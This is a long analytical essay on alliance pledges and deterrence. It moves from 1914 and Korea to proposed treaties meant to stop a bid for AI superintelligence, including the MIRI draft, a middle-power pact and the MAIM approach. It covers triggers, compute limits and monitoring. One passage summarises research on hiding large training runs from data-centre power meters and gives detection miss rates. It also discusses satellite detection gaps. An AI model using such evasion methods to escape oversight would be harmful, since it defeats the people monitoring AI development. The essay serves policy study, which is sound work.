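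Grey's ambiguity did not restrain Russia, which ordered general mobilisation on 30 July without any British promise. It seems to have had more effect on France. The French government kept its troops ten kilometres back from the German border, largely so that the British would see Germany as the aggressor. Bethmann Hollweg similarly waited for Russia to mobilise first so that Russia would take the blame. This was the "blame game" that Crawford described. Each side changed how its actions would look to Britain more than its plans.

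### Why a vague stance can be the best choice

Zagare and Kilgour (2006), in *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence*, use a formal model to explain why a guarantor might reasonably behave as Grey did. The rival is Germany, the partner is France and the guarantor is Britain. They move in this order:

1. The rival makes a demand or accepts the status quo.
2. If there is a demand, the partner concedes or holds firm.
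3. If the partner holds firm, the guarantor decides whether to support it.
4. If the guarantor gives support, the rival backs down or goes to war. If it doesn't, the partner has to give in, and then either stays with the guarantor or realigns, which means ending the relationship.

The guarantor cares little about the dispute itself. It would rather let the partner lose than fight a war, but would rather fight than see the partner realign. It doesn't know whether the partner would leave or whether the rival would fight.

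In the model's numerical example, the guarantor gets 1 from war, 2 from abandoning a partner that stays, and 0 from abandoning a partner that leaves. If the rival is certain to fight, the guarantor does better by supporting the partner only if the partner is more than 50% likely to leave. When everyone knows the chance is that high, the rival expects the guarantor to fight and makes no demand. A firm pledge then works because the guarantor has a strong reason to keep it.

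When the partner is more likely to stay in the alliance, a guarantor that promised firm support would be tempted to break its word, and the rival would know this. The guarantor's best course is then what Zagare and Kilgour call a "straddle strategy", in which it supports the partner only some of the time (between 44 and 50 per cent in their example). The uncertainty makes the partner more willing to concede and deters some rivals, but it never deters a rival that would rather fight than back down. If the partner's threat to leave is also weak, even a rival that would back down will sometimes risk making a demand.

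War can follow even when the guarantor has made the best choice open to it. This conclusion depends on the guarantor being unable to commit itself in advance, whereas in Benson's theory it can commit to a chosen probability of intervening.

Zagare and Kilgour use the model to dispute Crawford's view that Grey failed because France and Germany had strong allies to fall back on. They doubt that Germany would have avoided a war with France just because it lacked Austrian support. In their view, Grey's policy was sound but failed because the German leaders had come to prefer a European war to backing down. In the Moroccan crises of 1905 and 1911, a more hesitant Germany had made demands and then retreated.

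The model fits 1914 imperfectly. Zagare and Kilgour accept that France was not going to realign with Germany, so they instead use Britain's uncertainty about what would follow if it abandoned France. The model allows for only one partner, and Russia would have suited that role better than France. In March 1914 the British ambassador in St Petersburg warned Grey that Russia would stop being a friend if Britain failed to support it, and British officials feared that Russia might make a deal with Germany.

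The main evidence that Germany preferred war to backing down is that it went to war. Zagare and Kilgour note that it would have behaved the same way if its leaders had preferred war even to the status quo, in which case no pledge could have deterred them. The model gives good reason to think Grey's policy was reasonable, but we can't use it to determine whether a different policy would have kept the peace.

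### Whether a clear pledge would have prevented the war

Sazonov wrote in his memoirs that Grey might have saved humanity from the war by declaring early that Britain stood with France and Russia. Grey's Cabinet colleague David Lloyd George also thought a timely warning would have changed the outcome. On 25 July 1914, the senior Foreign Office official Eyre Crowe thought Germany might still hesitate if it expected Britain to be on the other side.

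Mombauer (2016), in *Sir Edward Grey, Germany, and the Origins of the First World War*, argues that these critics exaggerate Britain's influence. Lichnowsky repeatedly warned Berlin that Britain would probably fight, and his superiors ignored him. They also didn't know how divided the British Cabinet was, so its indecision can't have encouraged them. They hoped for British neutrality but were prepared to go ahead without it. According to *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (1914-1918-online), Lichnowsky's testimony, published in Sweden in 1918, supports this view.

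But British warnings had affected German policy before. In December 1912 Grey cautioned Lichnowsky that Russia would fight if Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia. *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014) recounts that after news of the British position reached Berlin, the Kaiser's military council decided to withdraw the support it had promised Vienna. But the council only postponed a general war until Germany had enlarged its army and widened the Kiel Canal for its biggest warships. The canal was ready by the summer of 1914.

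Bethmann Hollweg's telegrams of 30 July are further evidence that a warning could influence at least the chancellor. Italy's foreign minister also thought that Berlin had become more conciliatory once it expected Britain to fight. Grey's attitude probably made some difference to German resolve, but too late to stop Austria-Hungary, so Mombauer goes too far in concluding that it made not "the slightest difference".

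It is harder to see how Grey could have given a firm pledge earlier. By Mombauer's account, only Grey and Winston Churchill, who was in charge of the navy, favoured intervention in the Cabinet on 29 July. Two days later, Crowe argued in a memorandum to Grey that abandoning France would ruin Britain's reputation. According to the introduction to *British Documents on the Origins of the War, 1898-1914* (Gooch and Temperley, 1926), Grey largely agreed but could not act because the Cabinet and the country were so divided. Most of the doubters supported intervention only when Germany threatened Belgium.

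A public pledge would also have encouraged Russia, which had mobilised even without one. Grey could have avoided this by privately warning Berlin two or three weeks before he did on 29 July, without promising Russia anything. The Cabinet might have revolted if the warning had leaked. Warning Berlin earlier was still probably his best alternative, though German leaders who thought time was on Russia's side might have chosen war anyway.

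### Acheson's defence perimeter

On 12 January 1950 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, gave a speech that critics have blamed for the Korean War. He described a "defensive perimeter" running from the Aleutian Islands through Japan and the Ryukyus to the Philippines, which left out South Korea and Taiwan. If an attack came elsewhere, he said, the people under attack would have to resist first and then rely on the United Nations. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June, and within a week President Harry Truman committed American ground troops.

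The timing favours Acheson's critics. In 1949 Soviet leader Joseph Stalin had refused to support an invasion by North Korean leader Kim Il Sung. On 30 January 1950, eighteen days after Acheson's speech, Stalin told Kim that he was ready to help. According to a Soviet account of their talks that April, Stalin said the mood in the United States was against interfering.

But Stalin had reasons besides Acheson's speech to think the United States would not defend South Korea. American combat troops had left the country in June 1949, the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb that August, and the United States had not fought to prevent the communist victory in China. General Douglas MacArthur had publicly described a similar defence line in 1949. A week after Acheson's speech, the House of Representatives narrowly rejected a bill to give South Korea economic aid. When Kim renewed his request on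 17 January, he argued that it was Korea's turn after China's, and did not rely on the speech.

The speech was probably one of several signs that the United States was unlikely to help, and less important than the withdrawal of its troops. Stalin was still not certain that the United States would stay out. He made Kim obtain Mao Zedong's approval and warned him not to expect Soviet troops if the war went badly.

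Washington refused to give Syngman Rhee tanks and heavy artillery, partly because it feared he would invade the North. The refusal made a southern attack less likely but left the South without tanks when the North attacked.

### Signs of failure and how to correct them

A guarded pledge is most likely to fail when the rival doubts it and the partner relies on it. On 29 July 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, was still bidding for British neutrality. Three days later the French ambassador in London, Cambon, feared that Britain would stay out and threatened that France would "not move a finger" to save Britain from Germany later. A guarantor can look for this pattern by comparing the rival's war plans with the partner's. If the rival's plans leave out the guarantor's forces and the partner's plans depend on them, the rival and the partner have probably both misread the pledge.

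The guarantor can then tell each government what it least wants to hear, as Grey eventually did. This may alarm the partner, and it may lead to accusations of double-dealing if the two governments learn what the other was told. The guarantor could reduce the risk of such accusations by telling both, in the same words, that it has not decided and that neither should plan on getting the answer it prefers.

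Another warning sign is a private assurance that goes further than the public text, as Germany's did on 5 and 6 July 1914. The guarantor can withdraw the assurance or add a condition, such as requiring its consent before the partner sends an ultimatum. Germany could have done this with little damage before Austria-Hungary issued its demands on 23 July, though Austria-Hungary would have resented it and might have doubted later promises. By the time Bethmann Hollweg tried to hold Vienna back, Austria-Hungary was already at war and could not easily retreat without humiliation.

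Officials of the same government sometimes give different answers. On 30 July 1914, while Bethmann Hollweg was urging Vienna to accept mediation, the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, was urging it to mobilise against Russia. The Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, reportedly asked who was in charge in Berlin. American officials also contradicted one another before the Korean War. In May 1950 Senator Tom Connally suggested that the United States might have to abandon South Korea. On 19 June John Foster Dulles, then an adviser to the State Department, told South Korea's parliament that the country was not alone.

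Critics cited by Benson likewise blame mixed American signals for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, and contradictory statements about Taiwan carry the same risk. A government can avoid mixed signals by having every official repeat a single authoritative statement, but if officials contradict each other because they disagree, they must first settle the disagreement. In July 1914, doing so might have broken up the British Cabinet before the crisis reached its height. A government that can't agree on what it would do can still agree on who may speak about it, though it will have trouble stopping a king or a senator from speaking.

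Military deployments can also commit a state to fight before its leaders have decided to. By 1914 Germany's only plan for a war with Russia began with an attack on France through Belgium. On 1 August, when the Kaiser thought Britain would stay neutral, he wanted to send the whole army east instead, but Moltke told him the army could not change its plan. Germany needed another plan that let its leaders wait or fight on one front. Keeping one ready would have taken staff and railway planning every year, and using it might have given France time to attack first.

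Britain had a milder version of this problem. In 1912 France moved most of its battle fleet to the Mediterranean while Britain concentrated its own in the North Sea. The two governments agreed in writing that this did not oblige either to fight, but the arrangement left France's northern coast exposed. On the night of 1 August 1914, according to The Gazette's *World War 1*, Grey told Churchill that he had just done "a very important thing" by telling Cambon that Britain would not let the German fleet into the Channel. The Cabinet did not approve a promise to protect the French coast until the next day. To keep its freedom to stay out, Britain would have had to leave enough ships in the Mediterranean for France to guard its own northern coast, which would have weakened the fleet facing Germany.

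## How proposed agreements against an AI bid word their pledges

Some German officials in 1914 preferred an early war with Russia because they expected Russia to grow stronger. A government watching a rival build very powerful AI could reason the same way and decide to destroy the project while it still can. Several researchers have drafted agreements to govern such action.

### From a prediction to a pledge

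In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that states would disable a rival's bid for AI dominance. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covert interference with a model's training to physical damage to data centres. If every power expected this, none would dare to try for dominance. To keep the stand-off stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, keep data centres away from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside the data centres.

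MAIM is a prediction about what states would do for their own safety. It contains no promise to a partner, so it has no wording that could entrap anyone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, lists as an open question whether states should write the red lines and the threat of sabotage into international agreements. States that did so would have to specify which activity justifies action, what members may or must do about it, who decides, and what the others owe a member that suffers retaliation for acting.

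Whether a defensive pledge covers a member that sabotages a rival's AI project depends on who counts as the aggressor. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND have called threats of such sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, that those words describe the pursuit of dominance, which can itself count as an act of war. If a coalition copied the Triple Alliance and excluded attacks that followed a "direct provocation", a member that bombed a data centre would lose its claim to help on the RAND view. It would keep the claim on Hendrycks and Khoja's view, because the rival had started the conflict by building the system. A coalition that didn't settle this in the text would have to argue about it after the first strike, as Italy and Austria-Hungary did in 1914.

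### Three published designs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the most detailed proposed agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, would probably kill everyone if companies built it with present methods. The agreement's fifteen articles would ban developing superintelligence. The United States and China would lead the coalition and try to bring in every other country.

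A separate agreement, also proposed in 2025, is for middle powers, which can neither win an AI race nor stop one alone. It could take effect without a superpower, once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population, so that the first to sign would not face a superpower by themselves. The population threshold is harder to meet, because the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia have only about 9 per cent of the world's people between them. The European Union and India together would meet both thresholds.

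The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (2026) extends MAIM and proposes that France, Britain and the EU act first. Its long-term aim is an international organisation that would keep most advanced computing power in a few monitored sites. Until that exists, European states would warn others that they might intervene against dangerous projects, and would also offer cooperation.

| | MIRI draft | Middle-power agreement | Multi-Sovereign strategy |
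|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Credible evidence of work aimed at superintelligence that breaks the agreement's limits | A list of red lines for AI research, each with its own penalty | Deliberately vague thresholds, such as AI doing much of AI research outside a common project |
| Response | Sanctions first, then sabotage or force if necessary and proportionate | Export controls, rising to complete economic isolation; force as self-defence | Economic pressure, then cyberattacks and sabotage, with missile strikes as a last resort |
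| Who decides | Each party, with a review afterwards | The agreed list for penalties; each member for force | Each state; later also a minority of members acting together |
| Who bears retaliation | No duty to defend the party that acted | Members apply penalties together to spread it | No duty to defend the state that acted |

### What members may do and what they must do

All three designs leave the use of force optional. Under Article XII of the MIRI draft, a party with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence, or is about to, "may undertake Protective Actions that are necessary and proportionate". Protective Actions include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The party must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a government.

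Force is supposed to be a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. But a party can skip these steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Article XII defines neither term, so a hawkish member could call almost any AI race time-sensitive.

The draft bases the right to strike on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A half-built AI system isn't an armed attack, and under the distinction that Rubin relied on, bombing it a year before completion would look more like preventive war than pre-emption. In paragraph 8 of the draft article, the parties agree not to treat such strikes on one another as aggression. That agreement doesn't bind a country that never signed, and a strike on such a country would be the most likely to start a war.

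The middle-power agreement would oblige members to impose economic penalties but not to go to war. If a country crosses a red line, every member must apply the penalty attached to it. The penalties start with tighter export controls and rise through sanctions and embargoes to full isolation. For extreme cases, members would recognise the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat "tantamount to an armed attack", which would permit any of them to claim a right of self-defence.

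The Multi-Sovereign strategy avoids fixed commitments because a state that names an exact threshold must act when someone crosses it or lose credibility. With a vague threshold, the state can judge each case and still keep its rivals cautious. This protects a government from being bound by its own earlier statements, a form of what Betts called self-entrapment. It gives much less protection from a partner, which can claim that the rival has crossed the undefined threshold.

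American ambiguity over Taiwan mostly concerns the US response to a large-scale Chinese attack. As the comparison in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* makes clear, everyone can recognise such an attack. The Multi-Sovereign strategy leaves it uncertain what would trigger a response. A cautious rival might stay well away from anything that could be a trigger, but a rival that wanted to comply would have trouble working out how.

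### Who decides that the line has been crossed

Under the MIRI draft, a party doesn't need anyone's permission to strike. An Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, reviews each action afterwards. If the council finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can call for sanctions on the party responsible or make that party give up AI hardware. This could discourage a small hawkish state. It is less likely to discourage the two council members, because according to MIRI's *Summary* the council governs by unanimous consensus. A member could block a finding against itself unless it had to stand aside from reviews of its own conduct.

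The same problem affects inspections. A party that suspects a secret project can ask for a short-notice inspection, and the host has to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council calling for one. But the council decides by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Each would then depend on its own spies to monitor the other. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to insist on independent intelligence anyway, and the draft obliges the coalition's technical staff to give both of them all the information it collects. The other members get no such access, so they would have to decide whether to believe what a superpower told them.

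An earlier version, published online alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, did slightly more for smaller members. Article XII required the council to report each action to a conference of all the parties. The later text drops that duty. A country that thought a strike reckless could still raise a dispute, and the accused party would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues hope these deadlines are short enough that parties will wait for a ruling before acting, but they accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

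The middle-power agreement sets the penalty in advance, so members can argue only about the facts. It relies on a separate verification system to establish those facts, such as the one in Articles IV to IX of the MIRI draft. But countries outside that system have no duty to admit inspectors, and both superpowers would probably be outside it at the start.

Once the Multi-Sovereign strategy's organisation existed, about 30 per cent of its members could also shut a project down through remote off-switches built into the computing sites. Requiring several members to agree greatly reduces the risk of acting on a false alarm. If there were ten members, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a project is dangerous, the chance of a mistaken intervention would be about 40 per cent if one could act alone and about 1 per cent if three had to agree. Real governments share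 intelligence and would often make the same mistake, so the improvement would be smaller. The strategy also weakens this safeguard by letting any state with the means launch missiles without a vote if it judged the case extreme enough. This exception is meant to keep a check on the organisation itself, in case someone captures it.

### Whether a member could be drawn into a conflict it opposed

The MIRI draft doesn't oblige any party to fight. Article I requires each party to assist "reasonable measures" against development in countries outside the agreement, or not to impede them. The earlier *Article I* used the wording "shall assist, or not impede", and the newer text changes the verb form but keeps the choice. A member that opposes a strike can therefore decline to take part. MIRI confirms that signatories have no duty to enforce the ban on non-signatories.

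Staying out may still be difficult, because "not impede" could be read to forbid a member from closing its airspace. In 1986 France and Spain refused to let American bombers cross their territory on the way to Libya, and the aircraft had to fly around them. Under Article I, the attacking state could call such a refusal a breach. The reluctant member would reply that the raid was not "reasonable", a word the article doesn't define. If it let the aircraft through, the rival might treat it as a participant. Scher and colleagues cite the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for Protective Actions. A country that hosts foreign forces may be hit even if it stays out of such an attack, as Qatar did when Iran answered the American strikes by firing missiles at an American air base there.

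Article XII also bars parties from responding to a "measured" Protective Action with reprisals or sanctions, so a member that wanted to show the rival that it disapproved could do little more than complain to the council. Leaving the agreement would take twelve months, and the departing state would have to surrender its large clusters of AI chips or make them unusable. It could still become a target if it later worked towards superintelligence.

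No article in the draft, as MIRI describes them, requires members to defend one another against retaliation. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) suggests a reason when it compares the agreement to wartime coalitions such as the Allies in the Second World War, which formed to defeat a threat, rather than to NATO, which exists to deter one. On this view, some governments and companies want superintelligence too much to be deterred. But the notes to Article XII call that article's "deterrence regime" central to the agreement. If MIRI is right that some projects can't be deterred, members will sooner or later have to use force, and the lack of a clause on retaliation will matter a great deal.

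The middle-power agreement could draw a member into an economic conflict that it opposed, because members must act "in unison". Once someone crosses a red line, a member has to join an embargo even if it thinks the embargo is unwise. This is meant to spread retaliation across the whole coalition, so that a superpower can't make an example of one country.

Members of a coalition can share responsibility for imposing a penalty, but the rival chooses which of them to punish for it. When Taiwan opened an office under its own name in Vilnius in 2021, China blocked Lithuanian goods, even though Lithuania belongs to the European Union, which negotiates trade as a bloc. The United States could likewise press members one at a time and offer each a reason to leave. The proposal's designers concede this and have suggested very heavy penalties for defecting, which the first version lacks. Those penalties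 would hold the coalition together, but they would also make it harder for a member that feared the next step to leave. A fund to compensate whichever member suffered most would spread the damage more directly, without making it harder to leave.

The same agreement doesn't require any member to go to war. But by recognising dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack, the cautious members would have endorsed the legal argument for a hawkish member's strike before it happened. They would also already be enforcing an embargo against the target, so the target would have little reason to treat them as neutral.

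The Multi-Sovereign strategy contains no wording that commits a reluctant state to fight, or to defend a state that does. The risk of entrapment comes from acting under a common name. If France, Germany and Spain jointly warned that they might intervene against an unsafe project, and France then did so, Germany and Spain could hardly claim that they had never supported the threat. In the later organisation, a shutdown could go ahead even if up to 70 per cent of members opposed it, and the country that lost its computing power might blame every member.

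In the terms used earlier, these designs give a hawkish member a licence but very little insurance. Moral hazard should therefore be weaker than under a defence pact, since a member that strikes first can't demand help from the others. Entanglement remains a serious risk because retaliation may hit the other members anyway.

### Automated research as a trigger

The most natural trigger for a pledge against an AI bid is the point at which AI takes over AI research. A state whose systems could improve themselves might get far ahead of everyone else within months. The Multi-Sovereign strategy uses this as its main example of a threshold, and the middle-power agreement is based on the same fear. But this automation happens gradually. Scher and colleagues cite a report from April 2025 that AI wrote as much as 30 per cent of Microsoft's code. By December 2026 it was writing most of the code at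 the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research.

If the coalition had set its trigger at AI writing half of all code, the leading laboratories would already have crossed it through ordinary commercial work. If it had used the Multi-Sovereign strategy's looser wording, under which the trigger is AI doing a substantial part of AI research, a hawkish member could plausibly claim today that the conditions for intervention exist. A dovish member could reply that people still choose the goals and check the results.

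Setting the trigger much higher creates a different problem. Suppose, as a simplification, that AI does its share of the research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. With half the work automated, research goes twice as fast. At 90 per cent it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Most of the danger therefore comes in the last few percentage points. A foreign intelligence service might learn that a laboratory had automated nearly everything, but it would find 90 per cent and 99 especially hard to tell apart. Even the laboratory might not know the figure, because it depends on whether the laboratory counts lines of code, experiments or hours of human work.

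A drafter could instead define the trigger by the rate of progress, for example a year's normal improvement in a month. That is closer to what states fear, but it relies on tests that the developer can run in private, and a rival may have lost the chance to respond by the time it confirms the result.

### Computing power as a trigger

The MIRI draft mostly avoids this difficulty by limiting the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It would also move every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, a common type of AI chip, into monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would have to run continuously for roughly two to four years to reach the prohibited level.

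Advanced chips are easier to find than ideas because their production depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them with machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Large data centres also use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. The earlier treaty text made the trigger even easier to apply. Under its *Article II*, parties would assume that unauthorised development above the limits was aimed at superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove the developer's intent.

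This clear trigger also covers far more than AI bids. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the computing power that the draft would allow, and by MIRI's count some thirty models had passed ten times the limit by that year. The limit would apply only to new training, but a company updating a chatbot would commit the same breach as a government seeking dominance. The words "necessary and proportionate" would be the company's only protection against a member that wanted to treat it as a military target.

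The limit would also become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model as capable as one trained at the prohibited level could be trained with less computing than the monitored level. Sudden advances could shorten this period. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself saved as much computing as about two years of ordinary progress.

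To slow the drift, Article VIII bans research into more efficient training, and a breach of that article also counts as a trigger under Article XII. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Evidence about such a group would be thin and easy to misread, which is the problem that counting chips was supposed to solve, yet the text would permit a member to act on that evidence.

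The coalition can also lower its limits as methods improve. Its technical body would update them, subject to a veto by the council, and the body's director-general could make emergency changes for up to thirty days without the council's approval. A legal project could therefore quickly become a target, and members outside the council would have no vote on the change. This would be like letting officials in an ordinary alliance change which territory the treaty covers.

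A better trigger might be conduct that is visible early and has few innocent explanations. Barnett and Scher mention a ban on putting data centres in bunkers or submarines, and breaking it could serve as a trigger. So could refusing an agreed inspection. Members could see a rival break such a rule, much as they could see an army cross the demilitarised zone in Korea. The first breach could bring sanctions long before anyone had to judge how close the rival was to dominance. These rules would not catch a project that stayed in the open and moved faster than expected.

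### Whether any government has made such a pledge

By December 2026, no government had publicly promised to help others stop an AI bid, or to defend a state that did so. Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. A year later Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, was still calling for a ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026). In October, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) discussed international limits only as proposals, and doubted whether states would accept the monitoring needed to verify compliance.

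Negotiators would find little to copy in national laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the countries best placed to form a coalition mostly prohibit particular uses of AI and seldom prohibit systems for their capabilities. Only a few have rules on the gravest dangers, and many of the rules on loss of control come from the United Arab Emirates. However, the study leaves out national security and defence rules, and governments might have given each other private assurances, as Germany and Austria-Hungary did in 1879.

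For now, allies' obligations after a strike on an AI project would depend on older pledges. If the United States bombed a data centre in China and China hit back at an American base in Germany, China's attack would fall within NATO's treaty area, and even allies that had opposed the American strike would have to decide how to respond. If China struck Guam instead, the treaty would not apply.

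## Balancing deterrence of an AI bid against restraint of hawkish partners

A coalition's new pledge against an AI bid would have to deter a rival with far more to win than an island or a border province. In the earlier toy model, the rival gained G = 4 if the guarantor stayed out and lost C = 6 if it intervened, so a probability of intervention of p = 0.4 was enough to deter it. Suppose lasting dominance is worth ten times as much (G = 40) and nothing else changes. The rival now holds back only if p is at least 40/46, or about 0.87. The hawkish partner, which gains B = 3 with backing and loses L = 7 without it, still holds back only if p is at most 0.7. No value of p meets both conditions, so ambiguity alone can't deter the rival while restraining the partner.

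Under a conditional pledge, the coalition intervenes whenever it concludes that a project is an AI bid. Such a pledge still deters the rival as long as the coalition misses fewer than about 13 per cent of real bids (6/46).

| Case | Lowest p that deters the rival | Highest p that restrains the partner | Share of real bids a conditional pledge can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.40 | 0.70 | 60% |
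| AI-sized prize (G = 40) | 0.87 | 0.70 | 13% |
| AI-sized prize, heavier losses for the rival (C = 20) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 33% |
| AI-sized prize, lighter losses for the rival (C = 1) | 0.98 | 0.70 | 2% |
| AI-sized prize, more desperate partner (B = 30) | 0.87 | 0.19 | 13% |

Ambiguity becomes possible again once C exceeds about 17. But at C = 20 the workable range is only 0.67 to 0.70, and no government can control other people's estimates that precisely.

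### What the numbers assume

The prize may be smaller than 40. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even a state with far better AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed opponent, because it could never be confident of destroying every weapon in a first strike or of stopping every other way to deliver a bomb. This argument is less reassuring for coalition members without nuclear weapons. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so G is the rival's own estimate of the prize, which may be wildly wrong.

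*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an extreme case of an AI race, in which the winner dominates so completely that nobody can retaliate. The prospect of a more destructive war makes each side in a nuclear stand-off less willing to strike first, but no such threat restrains the leader in this model. If the model is right, any punishment has to come before the rival wins.

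The rival's loss, C, may also be smaller than 6. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Rehman and his RAND colleagues that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. C would then be close to zero, and only near-certain intervention would deter the rival. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is still useful, because a determined rival would have to spend money on protecting its data centres instead of on research. This would slow the bid but not deter it. The coalition could raise C by also threatening the rival's other assets, but that would make a wider war more likely.

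The table also assumes that intervention always works. If the rival wins the prize whenever sabotage fails, the 0.87 applies to the chance that the coalition both intervenes and succeeds. If sabotage works nine times in ten, the coalition must respond to all but about 3 per cent of bids to deter the rival. If it works less than 87 per cent of the time, even a certain response wouldn't deter the rival. David Abecassis of MIRI doubts that sabotage is anywhere near that reliable. The Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed them but never stopped them.

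A partner government that expects a successful bid to destroy it has much more to gain from an early strike. If B rises to 30, a 20 per cent chance of backing is enough to tempt it to strike. If it would rather strike and fight alone than wait, withholding help won't restrain it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American AI projects, because it can't otherwise compete.

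The hawkish partner could also be the coalition's strongest member. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge preventive war unlikely overall, but think a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. If a coalition included the leading AI power, that member might therefore be both the most dangerous and the hardest to restrain.

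### How many bids a coalition would miss

The 13 per cent limit applies to real bids that the coalition misses, but the coalition can also mistake an innocent project for a bid. False alarms matter too, because a rival that expects an attack even if it complies has less reason to comply. If the coalition wrongly attacked 30 per cent of innocent projects, the limit on missed bids would fall from 13 to 9 per cent.

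Research on power meters gives a rough idea of what is achievable. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the electricity use of a data centre whose operator was trying to hide a large training run. Training alternates between computing and communication about once a second, and a meter outside the operator's control can pick up the rhythm. Of the eight ways of hiding it that they tried, only extreme variation in the work done per cycle defeated their detector. At its best, this method escaped detection in 13 per cent of day-long runs, with the detector set to give false alarms in 0.1 per cent. That miss rate happens to be right at the limit for G = 40. In small-scale tests, hiding the training also took 93 to 267 per cent more computing to get the same result.

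A real bid would probably take weeks or months, which would give the meter more chances to detect it, although an operator with a good disguise might escape detection every day. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can also set off the detector. The meter can show only that large-scale training is going on, not whether the training is for a bid for dominance or a new chatbot.

The coalition would also have to know that the site exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A data centre of that size has more than 600 times as many chips as the sixteen-chip clusters that the MIRI draft would monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite the research group Epoch AI, which located the sites of 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million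 advanced AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies should do better. Still, hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

A miss rate below 13 per cent therefore seems possible if a bid needs an enormous data centre and the host admits inspectors. It becomes much less likely if either condition fails. Better training methods will gradually shrink the data centre a bid needs.

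### Clear or vague red lines

Three of the seven conditions for deterrence that Abecassis lists concern the red line, the activity that would bring a response. The rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, and others must be able to explain beforehand where the line is and see when the rival crosses it. He thinks fully automated AI research, the line Hendrycks prefers, is a poor choice because it comes at the last possible moment and a rival can approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. He also finds the plan circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections nobody knows when to carry out the threat. He would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.

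Jason Ross Arnold warns in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid and sabotage it. It might also miss a new model design that needed few chips. A government that suspects its rival is close must either wait for better evidence or attack, knowing that its rival may be making the same choice.

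Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter without an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also rely on inexact words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold like "AGI" means too little to guide anyone, but they expect governments to clarify vague thresholds through regular talks and, if talks fail, through small acts of sabotage. Delaney adds that NATO has no exact rule for when it would shoot down a Russian aircraft, yet Russia is probably more careful than it would be if it knew its pilots were safe.

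These examples show that vague threats can work when the prize is small. A Russian pilot who tests NATO's patience gains very little. If G were 0.5 and C were still 6, a p of 0.08 would be enough. The examples don't show that the same vagueness would deter a government that expects to win lasting dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that intervention would be in doubt only during the early steps and almost certain near the end. But the rival could then take the early steps fairly safely, and the coalition would have to act when it had the least time. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Abecassis thinks it could happen too fast for a response.

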